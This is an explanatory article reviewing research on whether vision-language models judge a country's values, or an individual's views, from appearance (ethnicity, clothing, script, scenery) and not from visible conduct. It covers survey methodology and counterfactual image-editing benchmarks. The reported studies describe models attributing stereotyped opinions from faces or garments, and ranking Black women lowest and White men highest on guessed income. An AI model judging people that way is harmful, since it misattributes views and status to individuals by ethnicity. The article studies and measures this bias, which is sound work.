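# Visual shortcuts in cultural judgements by multimodal models: how ethnicity, clothing, language and scenery can stand in for value signals

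## What a vision-language model is asked when it judges a country's values

A vision-language model, also called a multimodal large language model, is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. More recently, researchers have begun to test whether the models can connect pictures with the social values of particular countries. A model may base its answers on how the people and places look, when it should rely on what the people do or what attitude they show.

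*ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) tests models with pairs of pictures that show different attitudes but otherwise look as similar as possible. One question asks about Brazil and whether trouble is almost certain to follow when a wife earns more than her husband. The model receives two comic-style drawings of a couple. In one, the woman's success has left visible tension between them, and in the other, they accept it and work together. The model must reply with the letter, A or B, of the drawing that better fits the typical values of Brazil, without ever seeing the words "agree" and "disagree".

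The model has to predict which way Brazilians leaned when interviewers asked them about wives and money, not give its own opinion or judge the truth of the matter. In text-only tests this difference affects the results. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured how far mentioning a country moved a model's answers towards those of real respondents, on a distance scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.007 closer when the prompt said the user came from the country, 0.031 closer when the model had to play a person from there, and 0.073 closer when it had to predict such a person's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no difference between the three. A score on the picture test therefore measures prediction, and is weak evidence about the values a model would express as its own.

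### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models join two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Software first cuts the picture into small square patches. For example, a picture of 448 by 448 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, yields 1,024 patches. The image network, known as the vision encoder, turns each patch into a vector (a long list of numbers), then revises every vector using information from the others. After many rounds, the vector for a patch on a man's forehead holds more than colour and edges, and may include information about his frown, his apparent age and the room behind him.

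A smaller component then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The language model receives the vectors for the two drawings, "Brazil" and the question as one sequence. In each layer of the network, an operation called attention adds to every vector a weighted mixture of other vectors in the sequence, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. By the last layer, the vector at the end of the prompt contains information from the country name, the question and both drawings. The model converts that vector into a probability for each possible next token, including "A" and "B".

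Some models add image information at intermediate layers instead of placing it in the sequence, and companies with closed models publish little about their designs. But nothing in the standard design separates what people in a picture are doing from what they look like. The vectors for a face can encode both its expression and its skin tone. Even if a test designer treats these as separate variables, the model separates them only to the extent that it happened to learn to during training.

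### What the World Values Survey asks, and how a country gets an average

The reference answers for Brazil and the other countries come from the World Values Survey (WVS), a cross-national survey of attitudes that began in 1981. Tests of current models mostly use its seventh round, Wave 7, for which GESIS counts 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories in its *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. National teams sampled adults in private households, according to Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues in *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set*. They aimed for an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries and at least 1,500 in large and diverse ones. Most interviews were face to face, but in a few countries, such as Canada and the Netherlands, people filled in the questionnaire online.

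The World Values Survey's master questionnaire uses several response formats. Respondents rate how important family, work and religion are in their lives. They choose up to five of eleven qualities, such as independence or obedience, that children should learn at home. They rate their agreement with the statement "On the whole, men make better political leaders than women do" from 1 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"). An item about wives' earnings has a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and a question about control over one's own life has a scale from 1 to 10.

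An analyst calculates a country's average by multiplying each answer's number by how many people gave it, adding the products and dividing by the number of valid answers, which excludes "don't know" and refusals. In the invented example below, 1,000 people in each of two countries respond to the statement about political leaders.

| Invented country | Strongly agree (1) | Agree (2) | Disagree (3) | Strongly disagree (4) | Average |
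|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 150 | 250 | 350 | 250 | 2.70 |
| Y | 0 | 600 | 100 | 300 | 2.70 |

For country X, the mean is (150 × 1 + 250 × 2 + 350 × 3 + 250 × 4) / 1,000 = 2.70. Country Y has the same mean but a different distribution.

Researchers test text models by asking them the survey question in words and comparing the reply with figures of this kind. Of the 25 studies that Libovický (2026) lists in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, nine use the WVS as their reference. Methods of comparison vary. Libovický rescales all answers to run from 0 to 1, squares the gap between the model's answer and the country average, and takes the mean over all questions. On that measure, the real populations of the United States and the United Kingdom differ by 0.009, and those of Germany and Iran by 0.069. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses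 ten questions to place the models and 88 countries on the same cultural map. Wedgwood and colleagues use the share of respondents who gave each answer instead of an average.

Close agreement with an average can mislead. In Libovický's experiments, a small Mistral model came within 0.022 of the US averages when it reasoned before answering and its answers were repeatedly sampled at random. That is about as close as one Western country is to another. The gap grew to 0.188 when the single most probable output was used instead. Even with sampling, the model's answers were not related to one another in the way people's are. Among people, for instance, views on religion tend to go with views on working mothers. The model's pattern of such links differed more from the American pattern than any two of the human populations compared differed from each other. The models in that study are old and small,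 but the weakness is in comparing only averages, so using a newer model does not remove it.

A test with two pictures needs an even coarser reference, because two pictures can show only two answers. Wang and colleagues keep the two ends of each scale and treat the end nearer the country's average as correct. In the invented example, the average of 2.70 is 1.30 from "strongly disagree" and 1.70 from "strongly agree", so the reference answer for both countries is "strongly disagree". That seems fair for X, where 600 of the 1,000 respondents disagree to some degree. In Y, however, 600 of the 1,000 agree, but the 300 who strongly disagree pull the average past the midpoint. A model that chose the "agree" picture for Y would be right about most people there but would be marked wrong.

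Real cases this close to the midpoint are fairly common. Wang and colleagues sort their 2,865 country-question pairs by distance from the midpoint. The nearest fifth lie within 0.061 of it on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 0.2 points on a four-point scale. X and Y would fall just outside that group.

### What a country average leaves out

People within every country disagree a great deal about values, and a national average hides this. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, report from one large body of survey data that nationality accounts for 6 to 26 per cent of the variation in people's values, depending on the value. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three surveys, including the WVS, and found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. However, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People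 Are Not Just Their Countries*, cite work by Akaliyski and colleagues that defends nations as strong cultural units, with larger effects than those of demographic groups within them.

Even on that view, a national figure does not establish what a particular person values. Smith and Bond warn against the ecological fallacy, the assumption that what holds between groups also holds between the individuals in them. In invented country X, guessing that a randomly chosen citizen would give the reference answer, "strongly disagree", would be wrong three times in four. Guessing only that the citizen disagrees to some degree would still be wrong four times in ten. The most common answer can be a poor guess too. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found that only 39 per cent of their sample from 14 countries gave the most common of seven answers to a question about attendance at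 religious services.

The survey figures also go out of date. Most Wave 7 interviews took place between 2017 and 2022, and a final update in April 2024 added 2023 data from India, according to the European Values Study's notice on *new dataset versions*. Wave 8 began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026 (Center for Political Studies, *World Values Survey (WVS)*). Answers can change substantially over decades. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compares the first and latest surveys in Australia and Pakistan. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. The nearest-end rule would give both countries the same reference answer today, "not mentioned", although their shares differ by 31 percentage points.

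Using the survey to test AI raises two further doubts. Wightman and colleagues think it highly likely that current models have memorised WVS questions and published results, so a correct text answer may only be recall. Pictures weaken this objection a little, since a model that has memorised the Brazilian figures must still work out which drawing stands for which answer. Wightman and colleagues also cite Alemán and Woods's warning that the survey's value scales may not measure the same thing outside rich post-industrial democracies. This is a serious problem for anyone who ranks countries, but a smaller one for testing which way one country leans on one question. Even then, a translated question may mean something slightly different to the people who answer it.

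### Value signals, appearance cues, shortcuts and confounds

A *value signal* is anything in a picture that bears on the value question. If the question is about respect for older people, a passenger giving up a bus seat to an elderly woman is a value signal. An *appearance cue* suggests a country or group without answering the question. Apparent ethnicity, clothing, written language, architecture, scenery and flags can all be appearance cues. For example, a Cyrillic sign above the bus door is a clue to where the bus runs but not to its passengers' manners.

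A *shortcut* is a feature that a model relies on because it often accompanies the right answer, even though the question is about something else. A commuter who boards any red bus because the bus home is usually red is using a shortcut, which can fail if the company repaints its buses. A *confound* is a factor that varies together with the one being tested, so an observer can mistake its effect for the effect of interest. If the bus company installs new seats in the week the school holidays begin, and complaints fall, nobody can tell whether the new seats or having fewer schoolchildren on board caused the drop.

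A confound in how a test is built can hide a shortcut in how a model answers. Suppose the pictures for the Brazilian question were chosen carelessly, so that the tense couple stands under a Brazilian flag and the contented couple in a snowy Swedish suburb. If a model picks the tense couple, it may have weighed the tension against what it has learned about Brazilian opinion, or it may have matched the flag to the word "Brazil", and its answer would be the letter A in both cases. Wang and colleagues try to keep such cues out of their pictures. They also instruct the model in the prompt to ignore ethnicity, clothing, language, architecture and scenery and to use only the visible value signals. Following that instruction requires separating value signals from the other cues, which isn't always possible. A headscarf in a picture about religion, for example, can be both clothing and a value signal.

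Whether a model goes by looks also matters outside the test, because an answer based on looks can pass for cultural understanding. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that it is not enough to observe that a model's answers change with the culture in the picture, and compares the changes with surveys of real people to see whether they follow reported differences. Where they do not, the model may be repeating a stereotype. When the picture shows an actual person, even accurate national figures do little to prevent mistakes. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague in a sari and asks what she probably thinks about working mothers. A model that goes by looks infers a country from the sari and then an opinion from the country, but the user sees only a fluent sentence about family and tradition. The colleague may have been born in Leeds, and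 even if she does come from India, the Indian average does not establish her own view.

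## How an appearance cue can take the place of a value signal

Suppose a photograph shows a father feeding a toddler at the kitchen table while the mother, with a laptop bag on her shoulder, leaves for work. She wears a shalwar kameez, and Urdu calligraphy hangs on the wall. A user asks a vision-language model whether these parents would agree with a World Values Survey statement that children suffer when a mother works for pay. The scene suggests that they would not, but a model could still answer that they would. The clothes and script suggest Pakistan, and the model has a rough association from training between Pakistan and disapproval of mothers working. It then bases its answer on that association, regardless of what the parents are doing in the photograph.

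An appearance cue can take the place of a value signal in three steps: *recognition* of a country or group, *recall* of a tendency that the model associates with it, and *override*, where that tendency decides the answer regardless of what the people in the picture are doing. If any step fails, the substitution fails. For example, a model may recognise Pakistan but associate no particular tendency with Pakistanis, or it may associate one and still base its answer on what the father in the picture is doing.

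An appearance cue has taken the place of the value signal if changing the clothes would reverse the model's answer but changing the conduct would not. This holds even if the links are not separate steps inside the model and the word "Pakistan" never appears in its output.

### Recognising a country in a picture

Recognition is the best documented of the links. Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, tested it with Country211, a set of photographs whose GPS coordinates give the true location. They showed 100 photographs from each of 211 countries and territories to six models: Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Aya Vision. Many of the photographs are hard to place because they show no famous monument or close-up of a national dish. In one from Afghanistan, a small Afghan flag identifies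 the country, but one person's appearance suggests another.

Without a list of options, the models named the right country for 25 per cent of the photographs on average. When they chose between the right country and four random alternatives, their accuracy was 75 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It fell to 62 per cent when the wrong options were neighbouring or culturally similar countries. Buildings and local writing in the background helped more than other features.

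The averages hide large differences between countries. On the open question, the models recognised 81 per cent of the photographs from Japan and 78 per cent of those from India, but under 10 per cent of those from Zambia and under 1 per cent of those from the Central African Republic. They named the United States, India and Brazil too often, and they placed many African and rural South American scenes in India. For most North African countries, Kadiyala and colleagues counted roughly 80 to 120 such answers out of 600. A model that gets the country wrong can still substitute appearance for values, for example by taking an Algerian kitchen for an Indian one and then crediting the family with Indian opinions.

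Newer models recognise places more reliably. In *Where or Who?* (2026), Gemini-3.8-Flash identified the country of 66 per cent of 5,000 street photographs, and GPT-6.1-Sol 58 per cent. Country211 used different pictures, so these figures do not measure progress since then. But on a smaller set from the same Flickr collection as Country211, Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 70 per cent of the photographs within 750 kilometres of the correct location. The researchers in both studies asked for the location, so the results show that a model can identify a country from a picture on request, but not that it does so when the user asks about working mothers.

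A street scene also contains much besides people. *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) tests what a face suggests by having four models match pictures of people with captions such as "A person from China." The models, ALIP, LACLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, are older than the chat models above. In this test, each model turned the picture and the captions into vectors instead of writing an answer, and the caption most similar to the picture counted as its choice. The researchers then calculated the share of each ethnic group's pictures that was matched to each country.

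BLIP-2 often chose the same country for people of the same ethnicity. In FairFace, a set of face photographs, it matched 67 per cent of White people with the United States and 80 per cent of Black people with the Democratic Republic of Congo. In a second set, SocialCounterfactuals, the same two countries were again the most frequent choices, at 58 and 46 per cent. OpenCLIP's choices varied more between the sets. For Black people, it favoured Ethiopia and Brazil in FairFace and Nigeria in SocialCounterfactuals, at 48 per cent.

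Each group apparently had its own list of eight to ten countries as captions, so the models could match a Black face to Nigeria, Kenya or the United States, but not to Japan. The experiment therefore shows little about whether the models can tell the groups apart, but it does show how unevenly they spread one group over the countries where its members live. An even spread over ten countries would give the Democratic Republic of Congo 10 per cent, and nothing in a face justifies raising that to 80 per cent.

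### Recall and override

Evidence that models associate a country with a particular tendency comes mostly from text tests. GPT-5.4's answers, for example, moved closer to those of real respondents when Wedgwood and colleagues named the country in the prompt. An experiment by Madasu and colleagues does not add to this evidence, although its captions included adjectives, as in "A lazy person from Jordan." Every caption in a comparison had the same adjective, and only the country varied. BLIP-2 matched 98 per cent of the Middle Eastern faces in FairFace with the lazy person from Jordan, 99 per cent with the honest one and 98 per cent with the dangerous one. These figures show that the model chose Jordan over Egypt and Iraq, but not whether it associates these faces with laziness more than other faces.

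A model that recognises a setting does not necessarily recall the values associated with it. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, two older models, Molmo-7B and LLaVA-v1.6, identified the religious setting of a picture in more than half of cases, but the kinds of moral value they attributed to the person in it barely changed between settings.

Override is the least certain link, and some evidence points against it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines what happens when a picture contradicts what a model knows about the world. The models often saw the picture correctly and had the relevant knowledge, but answered from the picture even when the task required the knowledge. Answers from prior knowledge depended on a small number of attention heads, the units that carry out the attention operation. When the researchers disabled those heads, the models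 could still answer from the picture. If values worked in the same way, a model should rely on the father with the spoon rather than on what it associates with "Pakistan".

That inference is shaky. The experiments did not concern cultural values, and they tested conflicts between visible and remembered information. In the kitchen photograph, the shalwar kameez is as visible as the spoon, so a model that defaults to visible information could rely on either.

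Wrong answers alone do not show that appearance has overridden conduct, because a model can also get answers wrong when it lacks cultural knowledge. According to *NormViz* (2026), which tests whether models can judge behaviour in pictures by a given culture's norms, this lack of knowledge is the harder barrier, whether the behaviour is shown or described. A model that ignores conduct will also be right whenever the stored tendency happens to fit. Accuracy therefore cannot detect override unless the test varies conduct and appearance separately.

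### The same cue in different tasks

A model can sometimes be right to use the calligraphy on the kitchen wall as a cue, depending on what the user wants to know. Researchers have given models at least three different tasks.

In one task, the user shows the picture of the kitchen to stand for a country they don't name, and asks how people there would answer the survey question. The model has to use appearance cues because it has no other way to tell which country is meant. It can still use them badly, for instance by relying on skin colour when there is legible Urdu on the wall. Even override is mostly harmless in this task, because the question is about many millions of people and one father feeding one toddler should hardly change the estimate.

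In another, the prompt names the country and the pictures are the answer options. *ValueGround* works like this, and Wang and colleagues contrast it with tests that require a model to infer a culture from an image. Once the prompt contains the word "Pakistan", an appearance cue adds nothing useful. A model that uses the cue makes an error because it answers the wrong question, namely which of two couples looks more Pakistani. As with the Brazilian flag, the model can then skip recall.

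How much this shortcut distorts a score depends on how the test's designers match appearances to answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions about Pakistan, each illustrated by two couples, one for each answer, and only one of the couples looks Pakistani. If the designers choose at random which answer that couple illustrates, a model that always picks the couple will score about 50 per cent. If they always use that couple for the answer that matches the survey, the same model will score 100 per cent, even if it knows nothing about what Pakistanis believe.

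Finally, a user may ask what a pictured individual believes, as in the kitchen example. Going from looks to a national average is then an error, as with the colleague in the sari. One might object that nationality is still some evidence, and that a guess based on it should beat a coin toss. It should, but not by much. In invented country X, where 60 per cent disagree to some degree that men make better political leaders, even a model with perfect recognition and recall is right about only 60 per cent of individuals. Now let it recognise the country in 70 per cent of photographs, recall the majority view correctly in 80 per cent of those, and hit on it by luck in half of the rest. It then gives the majority view 71 per cent of the time and is right about 54 per cent of individuals. (All these figures are invented, but none is especially pessimistic.)

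A slight statistical advantage is a poor reason to ignore what the person is visibly doing, and the guess misjudges people who differ from their country's majority. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* therefore treats agreement with surveys as a diagnostic tool and suggests that refusing to judge an individual may be the better response. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90 per cent of the time.

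### *Beyond Words*: showing a country instead of naming it

*Beyond Words* (Yadav, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a picture from a country brings a model's answers as close to that country's survey results as the country's name does. The models had to infer the unnamed culture. The ten countries were Brazil, China, France, Italy, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, the United States and Vietnam.

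The researchers searched the internet by hand for pictures in eight categories, including food, sports, landmarks and pop culture. They asked LLaVA, the family of models under test, to guess the country in each picture, and kept the pictures that it consistently placed correctly. The study therefore examines what happens after the models recognise the country.

The study compared two conditions. In the first, the model saw no picture and had to answer as someone from a named country. In the second, it saw a picture but no country name. The prompt told it to look at recognisable logos, people, colours, objects and symbols, guess where the picture came from, and answer as if it lived there. The prompt also included rules saying that the model must not refuse and that it could infer demographics from visual details. The models were therefore following instructions when they relied on visual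 cues, rather than taking a shortcut of their own.

For each question, the comparison is between two distributions over the answer options: P, the probabilities that the model assigns, and Q, the shares of real respondents. The similarity score for a country with N questions is

S = (1/N) Σ [1 − JSD(P, Q)]

where the sum runs over the questions. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from M, the average of the two:

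JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), with M = ½(P + Q)

The sums run over the answer options. With base-2 logarithms, identical distributions have a similarity of 1, and distributions that share no options have a similarity of 0.

A model can score highly with little knowledge of a country. In the invented country X, 15, 25, 35 and 25 per cent chose the four answers about political leaders. A model with no information about the country that gave each option 25 per cent would score 0.98. Real answers are often more lopsided, which would lower that figure, but a score of around 0.7 clearly does not prove an understanding of the country.

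Yadav and colleagues tested LLaVA models with 13, 34 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The table shows the models' average scores across countries and how many countries' scores were higher or lower with a picture.

| Model | Average with country name | Average with picture | Higher with picture | Lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 13B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
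| LLaVA 34B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA 72B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

No country's score moved by more than 0.03. France's score rose by 0.03 with the smallest and largest models and fell by 0.01 with the middle one. The largest model scored lower on average than the middle one, so scores did not improve steadily with model size.

Using a picture of a country instead of its name changed the scores on single topics far more than the average scores, which were nearly the same. With the 13B model, pictures raised the similarity for China by 43.7 per cent on social values and attitudes, and lowered it by 30.9 per cent on gender and LGBTQ questions. Across 15 topics and three models, the difference between picture and name was statistically significant in 30 of 45 tests, where chance alone would produce about two. It was significant for all three models on politics, demographics, immigration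 and race.

A second experiment used 107 family photographs from eight countries, from Dollar Street, a collection that documents homes at different income levels. Yadav and colleagues doubted that anyone can identify a person's country by looks alone, so they accepted a photograph if the right country was among the model's first two guesses. They told the model to consider how the people looked, their clothes and the background. The results were again uneven. With the 72B model, using photographs instead of names raised the similarity on politics by 27.6 per cent for the poorer countries and lowered it by 18.9 per cent on international affairs.

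These results fit the idea that a picture can stand in for a country's name, but the two averages would also be close if a model gave much the same answers to everybody. The study cannot rule this out because it has no condition with neither name nor picture. The significant differences show that the choice between picture and name affects some answers, but not how much either one changes the answers compared with asking the question alone. The study also cannot test override, because a plate of food or a landmark shows nobody doing anything relevant to the survey question. Its models have long been superseded (LLaVA-1.6 dates from early 2024), so the scores should not be read as estimates for current systems.

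### When clothing is itself the evidence

One can decide whether a woman's headscarf is a value signal or an appearance cue by borrowing a standard from *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), which looks for values in image generators' output. In that paper, each piece of evidence consists of an observation and an explanation of how the observation supports a value orientation in context.

Suppose a model is asked how important religion is to a woman pictured in a headscarf. Many women cover their hair out of religious observance, so the headscarf is reasonable evidence about her. It is also fallible, because some women wear one by custom or because the law or their family requires it. Now suppose the model is asked whether she thinks men make better political leaders. To answer from the headscarf, it has to assume that she is probably Muslim and that Muslims tend to think so, which means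 relying on a stored generalization about a group. The headscarf is therefore a value signal for the question about religion and an appearance cue for the question about politics.

When the prompt names a country and the options are pictures, the same visual cue can indicate both a value and a country. For example, a question about the importance of religion might offer two drawings of the same woman, with a headscarf in A and without one in B. For a mainly Muslim country where most people call religion very important, A is the right choice, and a model will pick it whether it treats the scarf as a sign of devotion or just matches the picture to how people in that country look. Asking the same question about a devout Catholic country distinguishes the two strategies. A model that treats the scarf as a sign of devotion still picks A, but one that matches appearances picks B, because bare-headed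 women are more common there.

Instructing the model to ignore clothing makes the problem worse, because clothing is the only difference between the drawings. A better design would dress the woman identically in both and show her praying in one. This reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, because people pray in recognisably Muslim, Catholic or Hindu ways.

Flags raise the same difficulty when the question is about national pride. Someone who hangs a flag from her balcony is expressing an attitude, but the flag also identifies the country. Wang and colleagues exclude flags and readable text from all their drawings, which is the safe choice for a test but rules out some of the most natural ways to depict patriotism.

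Asking a model for its reasons only partly solves the problem. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025), models guess people's occupations from photographs and explain their guesses. For one photograph, the explanation showed that the model relied on cultural identifiers such as a turban, whereas a human viewer might look first at the person's eyes. But the study also warns that visual cues may influence a prediction without appearing in the stated reasoning. A model that cites the woman's prayer may still have based its answer on her headscarf.

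## What changes when only the person's apparent ethnicity changes

A model's stated reasons don't reliably show which cues it used, so researchers compare its answers across *counterfactual images*, versions of one picture in which a single feature changes and the rest stays as constant as possible. For example, an editor might replace a Korean woman eating kimchi with a man of African appearance and leave the bowl unchanged. The dish is still Korean. If the model now names a different country, it has reacted either to the man or to some trace of the editing.

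The experiments in this section test whether changing a person's face or skin tone can change a model's answer, and by how much. The models have to name the country that a dish or garment comes from, locate a scene, guess someone's income, recommend a salary, or compare people with cakes. Unlike *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, these experiments don't include questions about values.

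### Replacing a person in a photograph

Researchers can replace a person in a picture by first marking the pixels to be redrawn with a *mask*. An image generator then fills the masked area, a step called *inpainting*. It uses a text description, such as "a South Asian woman", and the pixels around the mask, so that the new face fits the light and the pose. An automatic filter rejects clear failures, and people check the remaining pictures for faults it misses, such as an extra finger or a bowl that has changed shape.

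A mask that is too tight may leave the original person's hands in the image with a new face. If the mask is too loose, the generator may redraw part of a hat or a spoon, which damages the evidence the model needs in a test about hats or food.

Newer editors work from the whole picture and a written instruction, without a mask. The results often look more natural, but the editor may redraw any part of the picture, so researchers have to check that the background stayed the same.

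### MixCuBe: the same dish, a different diner

In *WHEN TOM EATS KIMCHI*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) built MixCuBe, a set of 2,500 images from five cultures that covers three kinds of cultural marker, including food and clothing. They built it with masks, inpainting, a filter and a human check, making versions of each original photograph with people of four apparent ethnicities. They then asked three models to identify the marker's country of origin.

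Accuracy fell by 7.64 per cent on average after the edits, but by only about 2 per cent when the new person resembled the country's original population. Because those pictures went through the same editing as the others, they serve as a control, and their 2 per cent fall is a rough estimate of the effect of editing alone. On that estimate, editing accounts for about a quarter of the average fall, and the change in ethnicity accounts for most of the rest.

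The same control addresses a second objection, that the models may have seen the original photographs in training and could lose accuracy simply because editing makes the pictures unfamiliar. The versions edited to show a similar-looking person are also unfamiliar, so this cannot easily explain why the models were less accurate on the other edited versions.

The largest fall, 58 percentage points, is harder to interpret. GPT-4o, the best of the three models overall, identified Azerbaijani clothing correctly in 79 per cent of the originals but in only 21 per cent of one set of edits. Its accuracy also fell to 29 per cent when the new person was "Caucasian". If that is the closest of the four labels to how Azerbaijanis look, accuracy fell by 50 points with little change in apparent ethnicity, perhaps because the generator redrew part of a headdress.

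It may not be the closest, though. Azerbaijan lies in the Caucasus, but in everyday English "Caucasian" usually means white, and an image generator given that word may well draw someone who looks northern European. "South Asian" is just as crude, since it covers people from Kashmir to Sri Lanka. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are coarse and that editing traces and training data may have affected the results. The 58-point drop is therefore a poor measure of the effect of ethnicity alone.

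The models were more accurate and less sensitive to the edits for high-resource cultures, which have plenty of text and pictures for training. This makes sense if a model relies little on the wearer's face when it can recognize the garment well. It also suggests that newer models, which can recognize more garments, might be less easily misled than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, although MixCuBe has no results for newer models.

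For value judgements, MixCuBe bears only on recognition. Naming a garment's country tests neither recall nor override.

### How much of the effect is damage from editing?

Models can pick up traces of editing that people overlook. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, a 2024 study, shows this for image-captioning systems. Systems trained on real photographs supplemented with inpainted ones tended to predict "woman" for inpainted test pictures. Systems trained only on synthetic pictures, where every group had the same traces, gave nearly the same answers for original and inpainted pictures. There is no particular reason why GPT-4o should have learned to link inpainting with women, but the result shows that editing traces can become a shortcut.

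Image editors do not alter all groups equally, so the traces they leave do not cancel out when groups are compared. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three image editors 84 portraits with instructions such as making the person a doctor or a cleaner. No instruction mentioned skin, yet two models used as judges rated the skin as lighter in 62 to 71 per cent of the results, depending on the editor. The rate was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black portraits and 44 per cent for White ones.

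Human raters confirmed that the groups differed, but they saw a smaller change than the judging models did. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 is the lightest, they rated the editor FLUX.2-dev 3.22 on average, while the models rated it 3.64 for the same pictures. Even the smaller change is a problem for counterfactual tests, because an editor that alters some groups more than others can add one confound while removing another.

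Researchers can measure how much editing has damaged the rest of a photograph by hiding the edited person. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) inserted people of seven apparent races into 329 photographs with nobody in the foreground, and asked models where each photograph was taken. GeoCLIP, a specialised system that returns coordinates, came within 2,500 kilometres for 81.9 per cent of the originals but only 55.3 per cent of the pictures with an added person. When the researchers blacked out the added person and the same area of the original, accuracy was 72.7 per cent for the edited pictures and 73.4 per cent for the originals.

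Of the total loss of 26.6 points, 8.5 came from blocking part of the scenery and 0.7 from changes elsewhere in the picture. Blurring the person's face recovered 8.4 points, which leaves 9.0 for the rest of the person, including clothes, visible skin and pose. The person therefore accounts for about two thirds of the loss, but not all of that is an effect of ethnicity, because any stranger in the foreground may distract a model.

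The direction of the errors is better evidence. Adding a Black person to a scene moved GeoCLIP's answer to a region that the study associates with Black people in 37.1 per cent of the cases where it had not already chosen one. For White people and the regions associated with them, the figure was 16.5 per cent. Some of these moves would happen by chance, and the regions differ in size, but the rates stayed similar overall when the researchers adjusted for area.

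The masking test covered only GeoCLIP, which cannot hold a conversation. General vision-language models also lost accuracy when a person appeared, though usually less than GeoCLIP did. Qwen3-VL-30B fell from 86.3 to 72.9 per cent, and Gemma 3 27B from 80.6 to 67.8. It is unknown how much of these losses came from the person blocking the scenery and how much from the person's looks.

### FOCUS and REFLECT: ten faces in one photograph

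Ethnicity rarely varies alone in ordinary photographs. If most White people in a collection stand in boardrooms and most Black people in restaurant kitchens, a model that judges income by the room will seem to judge it by ethnicity. Changing only the person's apparent ethnicity, while keeping the room and clothing the same, removes this confound.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCUS, a set of 480 images. The researchers started with eight real photographs for each of six occupations: chief executive, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to edit each photograph into ten versions, one for every combination of two genders and five races (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). They told the model not to change the clothing, pose,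 expression or background.

The editor largely followed its instructions. Differences between versions were about six times as large inside the face area as outside it, and GPT-4o identified the intended race in 97.9 per cent of a sample. The edits were therefore recognisable, but a caricature would be too, so this result does not show whether "Latino" or "Asian" faces represent such broad groups well.

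The control seems to matter. Chen and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, a set of uncontrolled real photographs. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the answers about one group departed from those about everybody. For salary guesses, the divergence for Middle Eastern people was 12 times as large on the uncontrolled photographs, and for Black people five times. For guesses about education, however, it was smaller on the uncontrolled photographs for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people. Background and clothing can evidently hide a difference as well as exaggerate one. (The two sets also contain different people and scenes, so lack of control may not explain the whole gap.)

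REFLECT, the benchmark built on these pictures, has three tasks. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Qwen-3-VL-Plus, Llama-3.2-90B and DeepSeek-VL2. Not every model has usable results on every task; DeepSeek-VL2, for example, often gave the same option regardless of the picture.

#### Choosing between two faces

In the first task, a model sees two versions of one photograph and chooses the person who seems to have a higher income, to be better educated, or to be more approachable for directions. The researchers asked each question twice, swapping the order of the pictures the second time, and kept a comparison only if the model chose the same person both times. They discarded 19 per cent of the comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer.

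The ten groups form 45 pairings. The table shows how often, on average, the favoured group in a pairing won. These rates restate the paper's "polarization index", which measures how far the results are from an even split.

| Model | Income | Education | Approachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

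With at most 48 comparisons per pairing, a model choosing at random would score about 56 per cent, so even the lowest figures are well above chance. On income, Black women lost to nearly every other group, and White men usually won. Of the 45 pairings, 20 differ only in race, 20 in both race and gender, and five only in gender, so the averages do not measure the effect of ethnicity alone.

The prompt also limits what these results show, because it told the models they were taking part in a study of stereotypes and asked them to approximate how people in society might judge by appearance. A model that picks the White man may be accurately reporting a prejudice. So while the results are good evidence that the models associate faces with social tendencies, they are weak evidence that the models apply these associations without being asked.

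#### Guessing salary and education from one picture

In the second task, models guessed a person's salary bracket or level of education based only on their appearance in a single portrait. They guessed lower salaries for most non-White groups than for White people. The results for education varied more between models.

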